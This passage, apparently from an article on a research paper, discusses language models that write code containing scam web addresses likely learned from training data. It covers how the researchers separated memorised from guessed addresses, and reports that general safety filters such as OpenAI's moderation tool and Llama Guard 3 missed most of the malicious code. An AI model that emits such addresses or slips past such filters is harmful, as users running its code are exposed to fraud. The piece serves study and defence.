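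The evidence that the scam addresses came from training data is fairly strong. The models wrote the code without searching the web, and most of the requests in the stress test contained no scam address. The models also produced scam addresses that were missing from the original databases. After the team reported these, the maintainers of one database confirmed 62 and added them to its blocklist.

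A model can write a scam address without having seen it in training. Scammers choose names that sound like those of real services, so a model that invents a plausible address may produce one of them. A request based on a scam page may also name the fake product, which makes the address easy to guess. Researchers could separate memory from guessing by testing a model whose training corpus is public, such as Olmo 3, and searching the corpus for each scam address the model writes.

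Even if the addresses came from the training data, the test doesn't show which pages they were on. They could have come from the scammers' own sites, posts on trusted platforms or warnings about the scams. A model would also learn the addresses from a blocklist of scam addresses if the list were in its training text, much as GPT-5 may have learned some of the gambling phrases from lists of banned words.

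General safety filters missed most of the malicious code. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of 3,452 malicious programs, and Llama Guard 3 flagged 8.4%. Letting GPT-4o search the web and telling it to check every address reduced its rate of malicious code from 50% to 29%. Chen and colleagues recommend checking the addresses in finished code against scam databases before the user sees it, which would work whether the model had memorised an address or guessed it. When they wrote the paper, they knew of no commercial model with such a check.
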